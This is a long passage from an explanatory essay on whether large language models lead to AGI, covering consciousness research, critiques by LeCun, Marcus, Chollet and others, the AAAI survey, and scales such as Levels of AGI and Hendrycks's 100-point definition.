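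Much of what Claude does doesn't depend on the J-space. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with "French". Claude then identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. When the researchers suppressed the whole J-space, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

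This fits the theory's division between flexible conscious thought and automatic processing surprisingly well. It is also the best evidence so far that a system may need something like functional consciousness to be general. The evidence comes from one company's study of its own models, although Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on a model from another developer.

Gurnee and colleagues took no position on phenomenal consciousness. They did not claim that Claude has the full architecture that global workspace theory attributes to the brain, and they found no clearly separate modules in the model. In the brain, signals loop back through the same circuits, while the broadcast in Claude takes place during a single pass through the layers. It is also unclear whether information enters the J-space through the same sort of sharp competition as in the brain.

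Outside experts differed over how much the results show. Dehaene and Naccache called them a landmark and thought Claude had many of the ingredients of consciousness. They also stressed that it has no body, no lasting memory of its conversations and no activity when nobody is using it.

In a separate part of the same commentary, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long agreed that some of the model's representations are specially available for reasoning and report. They were less sure that these belong to a single unified workspace. The method picks out patterns that widely influence what the model says, so their wide effects inside the network are unsurprising. Butlin and colleagues thought the results should make people modestly more confident that LLMs are phenomenally conscious, but remained highly uncertain.

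One of their reasons also applies to IDA. Scientists developed global workspace theory by comparing conscious and unconscious states in people. This comparison can't show whether consciousness also depends on something common to both states, such as being alive or having a body. A workspace might therefore explain why some states in a human brain are conscious, yet not be enough to make a computer conscious.

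### Four combinations

Generality and phenomenal consciousness can be combined in four ways. The table gives the most plausible examples, since nobody can be certain whether any system is conscious, except perhaps themselves.

| | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| **Not conscious** | AlphaFold, and IDA if a workspace is not enough for experience | A possible AGI that does most human jobs but feels nothing |
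| **Conscious** | A possible computer copy of a bee's brain, if bees have experiences and copying preserves them | A human being, and possibly a computer copy of a human brain |

Under the definitions in use, a system is an AGI if it belongs in the right-hand column. A system moves from left to right as it becomes more general, and whether it is conscious doesn't tell us how general it is or whether its builders' methods can make it more general. If Dehaene and Naccache are right about consciousness, IDA might belong in the bottom row, but it would still be a narrow program for assigning sailors.

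Nobody knows whether general ability brings experience with it. If it does, the top right-hand cell will always be empty and every AGI will be conscious, but the systems that led to AGI needn't have been, just as the first transformer, a translation system, didn't have to be able to hold a conversation. So a system can be on the path to AGI even if nobody thinks it is conscious.

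## Large language models and the dispute over whether the method leads to AGI

Unlike the builders of AlphaFold and IDA, the makers of LLMs have to defend their method as a route to AGI. Critics conclude from how an LLM learns that the method can't produce an AGI, however good its answers get. If the critics are right, an inspector could tell that LLMs are the wrong kind of technology just by examining them, as a definition by route requires.

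### Enough, a part or a distraction

In early 2025 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that "just scaling up LLMs" would not produce AI at the human level, as Fortune (2025) reported. The word "just" matters, because people often confuse three claims:

- LLMs alone will become AGI, given more data, computation and training.
- LLMs will be one part of an AGI that also needs something else.
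- LLMs delay AGI, because they draw money and researchers away from better methods.

LeCun's sentence denies only that LLMs are enough for AGI, which is a question about what kind of system they are. Someone could agree with him, expect an AGI to use an LLM for language, and also think that AGI would arrive sooner if companies spent less on LLMs. That last view is about how much LLMs contribute to AGI, and it implies that their contribution so far is negative.

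### No learning after training

Peter Voss, an entrepreneur who wrote a chapter for Goertzel and Pennachin's book on AGI, argues in *LLMs are not the Path to AGI* that LLMs can't learn while in use. He calls them "read-only at runtime". Training the network is expensive, and its weights stay fixed afterward. If a customer corrects a mistake, the model will make it again in a later conversation unless somebody puts the correction into the prompt.

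Developers commonly work around this by giving the model a very long prompt, or by having software search a collection of documents and add the relevant passages. Voss objects that the model doesn't use such material reliably and that neither method permanently changes it.

Continuing to train an LLM can damage what it has already learned. If an accountancy firm trains one on its new invoicing rules, the model may get worse at writing French and solving chemistry problems, because the same numbers that store the rules also help with those tasks. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Engineers can run the training procedure on a single example, so Voss's claim that it inherently needs large batches of data isn't quite right, but they can't easily protect everything else the model has learned.

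This objection still holds. Agents now keep notes in files and read them before the next task, but notes work better for facts than for skills such as playing the violin, which a person can't learn by reading an account of earlier practice.

Whether fixed parameters rule out AGI depends on the definition. Voss requires an AGI to learn incrementally and in real time, so a system with fixed parameters doesn't qualify. A model that engineers retrained every month might still meet the definition in OpenAI's charter by doing most jobs better than people. Voss has a commercial interest in the dispute, since his company, Aigo, is developing a rival design that he calls the direct path to AGI.

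### Weak generalisation outside the training data

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has criticised neural networks since the 1990s for failing on cases unlike the examples they were trained on. In 1998 he described training a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. When given 1111, the network answered 1110, whereas a person who had seen the same examples would answer 1111. The network had learned about each digit separately, and the last digit had always been 0.

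An LLM can easily copy 1111. Marcus replies that this doesn't mean the weakness has gone, because a huge training set leaves fewer gaps where it could show.

François Chollet designed his ARC puzzles to find those gaps. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. In June 2024, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he called LLMs an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI, a term LeCun had used the year before. He blamed the success of LLMs for causing less research to be published and for drawing everyone to the same approach. *Thoughts on Francois Chollet’s belief that LLMs are far away from AGI?*, a forum post about the interview, reports his estimate that this delayed AGI by five to ten years.

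Chollet also said he would change his mind if he saw many cases of a model adapting to a task that was really new to it. A high score on ARC wouldn't be enough if engineers had trained the model on millions of similar puzzles.

Six months later he announced that o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, had scored 75.7% within a computing budget of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024. He credited o3 with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models" in a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, but not on the test puzzles.

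Chollet stood by his criticism of the older models. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) still held that large-scale pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) "has plateaued on true generalization". According to The Decoder, he sees 2024 as the year when research turned to "test-time adaptation", in which a system changes its own state to deal with an unfamiliar task. His present objection is therefore narrower than "off-ramp" suggests, and he has to account for systems whose best score on ARC-AGI-3, his newest benchmark, rose from under 1% to over 60% in six months of 2026.

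### No model of the world

LeCun wants a machine that can predict the consequences of its actions and use the predictions to plan. He doubts that anyone can build one mainly from text, and supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes per second, so the child has taken in

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

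through the eyes alone. That is about as much data as the text used to train a large LLM, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read.

However, raw bytes are a poor measure of what a child learns. Much of what reaches the eye is repetitive, and children who are blind from birth also learn that dropped cups break. LeCun's approach is to train networks on video to predict an abstract summary of what will happen next instead of every pixel. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and started a company, AMI Labs, to pursue this approach.

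Experiments on small transformers suggest that learning to predict sequences can produce a model of the world, though perhaps a bad one. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They could read the positions of the discs from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity as if a disc had changed colour, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

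Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a less encouraging result in 2024 with a transformer that gave directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Its routes were nearly always valid, but the street map they reconstructed from its answers included streets that could not exist. When they closed 1% of the streets, its success rate fell from almost 100% to 67%. Tests on ordinary journeys alone would not have revealed these problems.

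Richard Sutton raised a different objection to learning from text in September 2025, when he told Dwarkesh Patel that an LLM learns to predict what people would say rather than what will happen. A baby who drops a spoon sees it fall, whereas a model's prediction of a sentence about a spoon is checked only against what somebody wrote. Sutton thinks intelligence needs goals and learning from the results of one's own actions. Although LLM builders like to cite his *Bitter Lesson*, he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake LLMs because LLMs rely so heavily on human knowledge.

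Sutton's description fits pretraining. It is a poorer fit for the training DeepSeek described for R1-Zero, in which a program checked the model's answers, so the training depended on whether an attempt had worked. But a sum is much easier to check than a business plan, and Sutton can reasonably ask how far such training will extend.

### The case for the method

The main argument in favour of LLMs is that they have kept improving as their makers spent more on them. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results:

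L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28.

L measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, N is the number of adjustable values in the network, and D is the number of pieces of text in its training data. When N is 70 billion and D is 1.4 trillion, L is about 1.94. Making both N and D ten times bigger requires about a hundred times as much computation and lowers L to about 1.81.

Investors like the improvement because it is predictable, but it gets more expensive and can't take L below 1.69. We also can't use the formula to predict what a model with an L of 1.81 will be able to do. Inferring that the improvement will end in AGI would be a sophisticated version of the first-step fallacy.

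Companies then found further ways to turn computation into better results, including longer reasoning and reinforcement learning. Scott Alexander thinks they would do so again. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), he grants for the sake of argument that LLMs can't become AGI, and asks how much would have to change. LeCun would replace LLMs but keep deep learning, and Marcus would combine deep learning with something else, so neither proposes to start from scratch.

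To estimate the delay, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. In a common version, if a years have passed since the last big advance, the chance of waiting more than t further years for the next is

a / (a + t).

The transformer is nine years old, so there is a 75% chance (9/12) that an equally important advance is more than three years away, and a 25% chance that it comes sooner. For an advance as big as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, there is a 25% chance of one within about five years. He adds that ChatGPT came five years after the transformer mainly because companies had to build up computing power, which they now have.

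The figures depend heavily on which past advance the missing one would resemble. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes the reasoning methods of 2024, which by the same formula would put the 25% point about eight months away, and the neural networks of the 1950s, which would put it more than twenty years away. More than one new paradigm might also be needed. But he is right that "LLMs can't become AGI" does not imply "AGI is far off", and that conclusion doesn't depend on Lindy's law.

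### What the AAAI survey asked

Critics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. The survey was part of a study that 24 experienced researchers carried out between summer 2024 and spring 2025. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up existing approaches would produce AGI.

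AAAI (2025) received responses from 475 people. About 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, 53% were in North America, and about a fifth of all respondents were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. If the AGI questions attracted a similar share, the 76% comes from roughly 150 to 260 people, who may have chosen the topic because they had strong opinions about it.

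The survey's wording was "scaling up current AI approaches", which covers more than LLMs, although journalists often quote the result as a verdict on them. The question was also only about scaling, so a researcher who expected LLMs plus one new idea to produce AGI within three years should have answered "very unlikely". The survey is therefore decent evidence that many researchers did not think current methods were enough, but it provides little evidence about whether they expected LLMs to be part of an AGI.

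Answers to another question suggest that many respondents expected a combination of methods. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that human-level reasoning would need at least 50% symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules to symbols, as a calculator or a chess program does. It is hard to say how anyone would measure that 50%.

The panel also listed weaknesses, and some still apply more than others. The panel's doubt about long-term planning looks out of date, at least for software, since LLM agents now complete programming jobs that take a skilled person many hours. Agents partly make up for their poor memory of past events by keeping notes. Continual learning is still unsolved, and success at writing code does little to answer the panel's doubts about causal reasoning and the physical world.

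### What is an LLM now?

GPT-3 was a transformer trained to continue text. A current system starts from a similar network, but its makers also train it by reinforcement learning, let it reason at length, and connect it to a web browser, a programming language and files of its own notes. Fletcher and Khan describe a shift from the capability of a single model to the behaviour of a system that coordinates tools. When such a system fails, the cause may be the model, a tool or the permissions somebody set.

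This makes it hard to say who has won the argument, since both sides could agree about what o3 did and still disagree about whether it is an LLM. Alexander counts the reasoning methods of 2024 as a landmark on the way to today's LLMs, while Chollet counts much the same advance as a break with the method he had criticised. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, said that o1, the model before o3, was "just" an LLM trained with reinforcement learning, and that o3 came from more reinforcement learning.

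In 2025 Marcus argued that o3 and xAI's Grok 4 showed he had long been right to recommend combining neural networks with symbolic AI, because both models ran computer programs as part of their reasoning. When a model writes a short program to multiply two large numbers, explicit rules do produce the answer. If this counts as symbolic AI, the systems that companies sell as LLMs may be closer to what the AAAI respondents wanted than the respondents expected.

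Engineers got from GPT-3 to o3 by modifying the same basic model and keeping most of what they knew about training it, so "LLM" still names one line of development, which Dosi would call a trajectory, but it no longer names one mechanism. "A network whose numbers are fixed can't permanently acquire a new skill" is a precise claim about a mechanism and will stay true, whereas "LLMs can't learn on the job" could become false next year if engineers find a safe way to keep changing the numbers. Sceptics would then say that the old method had needed replacing, and the company would probably still call the product an LLM.

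### The exchange in Nature

In February 2026, *Nature* published an essay by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego, who think that current LLMs are already AGI by reasonable standards. If they are right, the question of whether the method leads to AGI is settled.

They compare LLMs with individual people, none of whom can do everything. According to Johnson, who wrote about the essay for the university, they sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation. In a separate study, people took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. The middle tier is expert performance, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they don't require because few humans achieve it. They say the best LLMs reach the lower two tiers.

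Chen and his colleagues also reject several common requirements for AGI. They argue that an AGI can make mistakes, since people do, and that it doesn't need to work like a brain. They also argue that it doesn't need a body that can move, and give the example of Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and whose intelligence nobody doubted.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published a short reply in *Nature* and a longer one online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that the essay confuses good performance on tests with general intelligence. They say that the term originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions, and that companies can train models for particular tests.

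They also argue that very different processes can produce the same output. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell whether a photograph had people in it, even when they had not seen the photograph before. This doesn't show that pigeons can reason abstractly. More recently, Quattrociocchi and others asked people and LLMs to rate the reliability of news sources. The two groups' final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident verdicts.

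The news experiment is better evidence than the pigeons because it shows a case where the different process leads to a worse judgement. A difference in process is an objection to calling a system intelligent only if there is such a case. The economic evidence in the reply is weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite studies from 2023 of which jobs AI could do, but these concern much older models. They also cite a forecast that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but firms may take years to learn to use even a very capable system well.

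The two sides disagree mostly about the standard for general intelligence. A model could match many individual people across a wide range of tasks, as Chen and his colleagues say, and still be too unreliable in new situations for Marcus to count it as generally intelligent. The reply also gives no reason to think further work couldn't make LLMs more reliable. That claim would need a separate argument about the method, such as Voss's or LeCun's.

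### Routes that got less money

Some prominent critics of LLMs work in China. Zhu Song-Chun, who left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 to head a new state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, contrasts parrots with crows. A parrot can repeat speech after hearing it many times. Crows in Japan learned, without thousands of examples, to drop nuts in front of cars and collect the pieces when a red light stopped the traffic. Zhu wants AI to be like the crow and calls his approach "small data, big tasks".

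In 2024 Zhu's institute presented Tong Tong, a virtual child in a simulated home who can set herself small tasks, such as straightening a crooked picture. Zhu gives her values, including a liking for tidiness, and her tasks follow from these values. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University has argued for a "third generation" of AI that combines explicit knowledge with learning from data, which is closer to Marcus's position.

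William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University collected such views in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025). They think the Chinese state has supported several routes to AGI, while American companies have invested mainly in one and may have few alternatives if it fails. China's best-known general systems are nevertheless LLMs, from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Tong Tong can do very little by comparison, though its developers have had far less money.

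### How a trajectory can fulfil itself

That difference in funding makes it hard to compare the methods fairly. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied a similar problem in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance. He found that the steady improvement in missile accuracy over several decades depended on continual work by laboratories and military officers, rather than following naturally from the technology. They had to keep the money coming and persuade others that greater accuracy was possible and worth having.

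MacKenzie concluded that a technological trajectory is partly a self-fulfilling prophecy. Under Moore's law, for example, a chip company that expects its rivals to double the number of transistors on schedule has to plan to do the same, and its suppliers develop the machines it will need. The doubling then happens partly because everyone expected it. Dosi stressed engineers' shared knowledge to explain why improvement keeps to one direction, and MacKenzie adds their expectations about each other.

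The same thing could be happening with LLMs. Company leaders predict that AGI is near, and Fortune says these predictions help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on hardware and energy. The money pays for chips, data and engineers, and as the models improve, the predictions look more credible. Other methods get fewer of these resources and do worse, so investors seem right to have ignored them. Alexander says that leading companies won't risk a new paradigm while LLMs still improve with scale. He offers this as a reason to expect continued progress, but Chollet's complaint was roughly the same.

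People and equipment can have the same effect. Fletcher and Khan hypothesize that companies' methods converge because a small group of specialists moves between them, and that this discourages work on methods that would do worse at first. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that research ideas often win because they suit the available chips. Transformers suit graphics chips very well, and companies now design chips with transformers in mind. TechSpot reported that Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who contributed to the AAAI study, told New Scientist that the huge investments in scaling were misplaced.

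Expectations can't make a method work, though. In the 1960s governments and manufacturers expected passenger aircraft to keep getting faster and spent heavily on supersonic ones. Concorde flew, but few airlines wanted it, and today's airliners are no faster than those of the 1960s. Investment may keep LLMs ahead of their rivals for years without taking them to AGI. If LLMs do reach AGI, the method will have led to it, even if another method would have been quicker.

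The claim that LLMs delay AGI is therefore very hard to test, since nobody can rerun the last ten years with the money spent differently. Cheap alternatives to LLMs provide a little evidence. In October 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung reported that a network with only 7 million parameters had solved 45% of a set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, more than many LLMs thousands of times its size. Her network can solve only the kinds of puzzles she trained it on. A company with an LLM to improve has little reason to find out whether a larger network of this type could do more.

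## Scales that grade systems between narrow AI and AGI

People who can't agree whether an LLM is an AGI may still agree that it is more general than AlphaFold and less reliable than a good accountant. Several groups of researchers have built scales for such judgements, so that intermediate systems can be graded instead of just being classed as AGI or not. Most of these scales grade a system by comparing what it can do with what people can do, regardless of how it works.

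### Levels of AGI

The best-known scale comes from Google DeepMind. "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks it can do to that standard, rated as either narrow or general.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
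|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not graded | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2, as of 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
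| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, the chess program Stockfish | None yet |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. A program that translates Finnish is Competent if it matches the median person who can translate Finnish, which is much harder than beating the average person. A general system has a given level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks. The chatbots of September 2023 were Competent at writing short essays and simple programs, but Morris and colleagues judged them only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so their overall grade was Emerging.

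Todd writes in *Do we already have AGI?* that the paper's 2025 update still had no system at Competent AGI. The consultancy Forrester also uses the word "competent" in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, its response to GPT-6 Astra, but it may not mean the paper's threshold, the 50th percentile of skilled adults.

Deep Blue and AlphaGo are a level below AlphaZero, perhaps because Kasparov won a game against Deep Blue and Lee Sedol won one against AlphaGo. AlphaFold is graded Superhuman because it predicts protein structures better than the world's top scientists. That grade is less informative than it sounds, since hardly anyone predicts protein structures by hand.

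The border between narrow and general is the weakest part of the scale. Scientific American pointed out that the paper doesn't specify which tasks to test or how many of them make a system general. Morris and colleagues acknowledge this. They expect the required share of tasks to be very high but below 100%, since people can't do everything either, and they want testers to keep adding new tasks. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to treating generality as all or nothing. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they propose five levels of generality, the fourth of which requires success in most human cognitive domains. Five levels make it possible to distinguish a system that has mastered a handful of domains from a chess computer.

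### Two of the principles behind the levels

Morris and colleagues drew six principles from a review of nine definitions of AGI and related ideas. The first is to judge a system by its capabilities, not its processes. They argue that what a machine can do is easier to measure than whether it thinks, and matters more for its effects on the world. Under this principle, an AGI needn't be conscious or learn the way people do. They add in a footnote that better methods for examining a network's internals might one day make process worth measuring.

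The lowest level of Morris and colleagues' scale doesn't quite follow their principle of grading systems by results rather than process. A customer can get a huge variety of jobs done to a human standard through Mechanical Turk, but they class it as "No AI" because people do the work, which is a fact about process. Calculator software beats every human at arithmetic, so they must also exclude it for some reason other than its results. These exclusions are sensible, but they show that anyone who grades machines by results alone must first decide which machines to grade.

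The sixth principle is to focus on the path to AGI and not just a single endpoint. This also helps people with different definitions of AGI place them on the same scale. Morris and colleagues match OpenAI's definition with Virtuoso AGI and several others, including Shane Legg's, with Competent AGI. Agüera y Arcas, who already counted the LLMs of 2023 as AGI, was in effect describing the Emerging level.

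They took the idea from the levels of driving automation, which run from no automation to cars that need no driver. The comparison also suggests that developers don't have to go through the levels in order. In 2013 Google's self-driving car project, now called Waymo, let employees try a system that drove on motorways under supervision. Some of them stopped paying attention, and one fell asleep. Google decided that this lower level of automation was a poor route to the higher one, so the project dropped the system and worked on cars that need no supervision.

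### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI at least as versatile and skilled in its thinking as a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points, and a system that scores the full 100 counts as AGI.

| Ability | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
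| Reading and writing | Understanding a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Algebra, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Finding the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reordering a list just given | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
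| Visual processing | Spotting what is wrong in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reacting quickly to an image | 3 | 3 |

GPT-5's score is the sum of its column:

9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57.

Each figure is a sum of smaller scores. On-the-spot reasoning includes 4 points for induction, of which GPT-5 got 2, and 1 point for adaptation, which it did not get. In the adaptation test, the test-taker sorts cards by an unstated rule and has to work out the rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

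Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a new model, but they don't seem to have published a score for any model released in 2026. The project's website, *A Definition of AGI*, gives 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still takes its ability scores from the same table. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so people who quote 57% as the state of the art are well over a year out of date.

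### How the average changes the result

With equal weights, the total is the same as the arithmetic mean of the ten abilities, each expressed as a percentage. An arithmetic mean lets a strength make up for a weakness. Ten more percentage points of mathematics are worth exactly as much as ten more of memory, even if the system has no memory at all. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, thinks this is wrong for general intelligence and proposes a family of averages that can be made stricter:

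M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p),

where each s is one ability as a fraction of full marks. When p is 1, this is the ordinary mean. Lowering p gives more influence to the weakest abilities. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean.

For GPT-5, the fractions are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. With p = ½, the result is 49%. The geometric mean is 0% because the memory storage score is zero. If memory storage rose to 30% and nothing else changed, as Fourati imagines for a future model, the arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 60% and the geometric mean from 0% to 54%.

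Fourati avoids the zero by replacing it with a millionth of full marks. He reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, using scores that total 58%, and the current figures give 15%. The replacement value is arbitrary. A minimum score of 1% would give a geometric mean of 39%, and it is hard to imagine a memory test precise enough to distinguish the two minimums.

His preferred measure averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. He notes that GPT-5 scores 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, one of Chollet's puzzle benchmarks, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. But those puzzles mostly test one of the ten abilities, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

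The case of Henry Molaison suggests that no single average is right. After brain surgery in 1953, he could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he still scored above average on intelligence tests, and few people would say he had lost his general intelligence. A geometric mean of his abilities would put him close to zero, while an arithmetic mean would put him near the top and hide his need for care for the rest of his life. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly note that an AI scoring 90% overall on their scale but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the ten component scores along with the total.

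Graders make other choices besides averaging. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) grants that the list of abilities comes from a theory that wasn't designed with AI in mind, but observes that graders still choose the weights, how to adapt human tests to machines, and the conditions for testing memory. The memory conditions matter a great deal because an LLM that saves notes to a file can recall yesterday's shopping list even though its network has learned nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn against mistaking them for real breadth.

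Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) take the opposite view in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They want to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose the parts and customers use them together. They accept the awkward consequence that a model counts as more intelligent when somebody writes better software around it, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

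Burnell and colleagues also propose ten abilities, among them attention, learning, planning and social understanding, but don't add the scores into a total. They would give the same tasks to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report what percentage of the adults the system beats at each ability. This is an easier standard than the one in "Levels of AGI", because a program might translate better than 95% of such a sample but worse than nearly every translator. So far they have published only invented profiles, because they consider existing tests inadequate for learning, attention and several other abilities.

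### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block gave the strongest argument against ignoring how a system produces its behavior. He imagined a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine for an hour. A typist can produce only so many characters in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. A large team of programmers writes down every possible conversation in which the machine's side is sensible. When the judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that message and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine looks for a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on.

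This machine would do as well as the people who wrote its replies, on any subject the judge chose, but it only looks up answers in a table. Block concludes that it has no intelligence of its own, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He accepts that a machine could be intelligent without working like a brain, as could a creature from another planet that thought by some quite different process. He rules out only certain processes, including table lookup.

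An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. If the judge sends just 14 messages, each of which could be any of a million sentences, the table would need (10⁶)¹⁴ = 10⁸⁴ replies to the last message alone, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block answers that the machine only has to be conceivable, because he is asking what intelligence is. That seems right about the concept, but testers still have a good defence. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued in 2007 that if a machine is far too small to hold the table, passing a long enough test is strong evidence that it isn't using one.

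Others accept that the machine is intelligent, or say that we can't trust our intuitions about something so far outside our experience. But it is hard to dismiss Block's explanation of the intuition, which is that all the cleverness in the conversation came from the programmers, just as the cleverness in a recorded lecture came from the lecturer.

For some purposes, how a system works doesn't matter. A lookup table that could do every office job would put people out of work as surely as a thinking machine would, and Morris and colleagues are right to give it a high grade if the grade is meant to predict such effects. How the system works matters more for predicting what the same method could achieve next. A table for conversations with only two messages from the judge would need about a trillion replies. At 100 characters each, they would take up around 100 terabytes, which a company could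 easily store. The table would get an excellent grade for very short conversations, but each further message would multiply its size by a million, so its builders could never extend it to an hour-long conversation.

Real systems can partly resemble the table if their training data included the test. Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that exams like the SAT and the bar exam don't distinguish a machine that repeats its training data from one with flexible abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues advise testers to reword questions, and Burnell and colleagues want tests that developers have never seen, so that performance gives some evidence of how a system reaches its answers.

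### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet's definition deals with Block's machine more directly. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he treats skill at a task as the product of intelligence rather than intelligence itself. Developers can buy almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough training data or enough built-in knowledge. He therefore measures how efficiently a system turns what it starts with into new skills. In a simplified form, the contribution of one task is

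difficulty of generalising / (built-in knowledge + experience),

and a system's intelligence is the average over a stated range of tasks. The top line is large when the task differs a lot from anything the system has met.

Two programs might play a new board game equally well, though the first needed 20 practice games and the second 20 million. "Levels of AGI" would give them the same grade at that game, but the first would be far more intelligent on Chollet's measure if both began with similar knowledge. Block's machine scores next to nothing on that measure because its table is all built-in knowledge. Chollet gets this result without restricting which mechanisms a system may use.

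The quantities in the formula are hard to measure because Chollet defines them by the length of the shortest computer program that would do a certain job, which nobody can calculate in general. His ARC puzzles are a practical substitute, since they require only basic knowledge, such as counting and recognising objects. Comparisons with people are also difficult, because people inherit a great deal of knowledge from evolution and nobody knows how much it should lower their scores.

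An employer choosing between two systems would also care more about skill than about how efficiently the system acquired it. The grading scales do include some learning. Morris and colleagues make the ability to learn new skills a requirement for generality, and Hendrycks and colleagues give 10 points to storing new memories and 1 to adaptation. A system that learned very slowly could still get most of the points on their scale.

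### Adaptive intelligence as a separate class

Boris Kriuk's *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), a book he published independently in May, proposes a new class for systems between narrow AI and AGI rather than a grade. He defines the class by hyperparameters, the settings that people choose for a learning system because it doesn't learn them from data, such as the number of layers in a network or the size of each training adjustment. A system has adaptive intelligence to the extent that it needs no such settings from people and still does well on a diverse set of tasks.

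He describes four stages. Narrow systems need many settings. Automated systems use another program to choose their settings, but that program has settings of its own. Adaptive systems need no settings, and general systems also form their own goals. He thinks scaling up LLMs has produced only "broader narrow intelligence". A large model can handle many subjects, but people still design it, and it can't turn itself into a different kind of program when a problem requires it.

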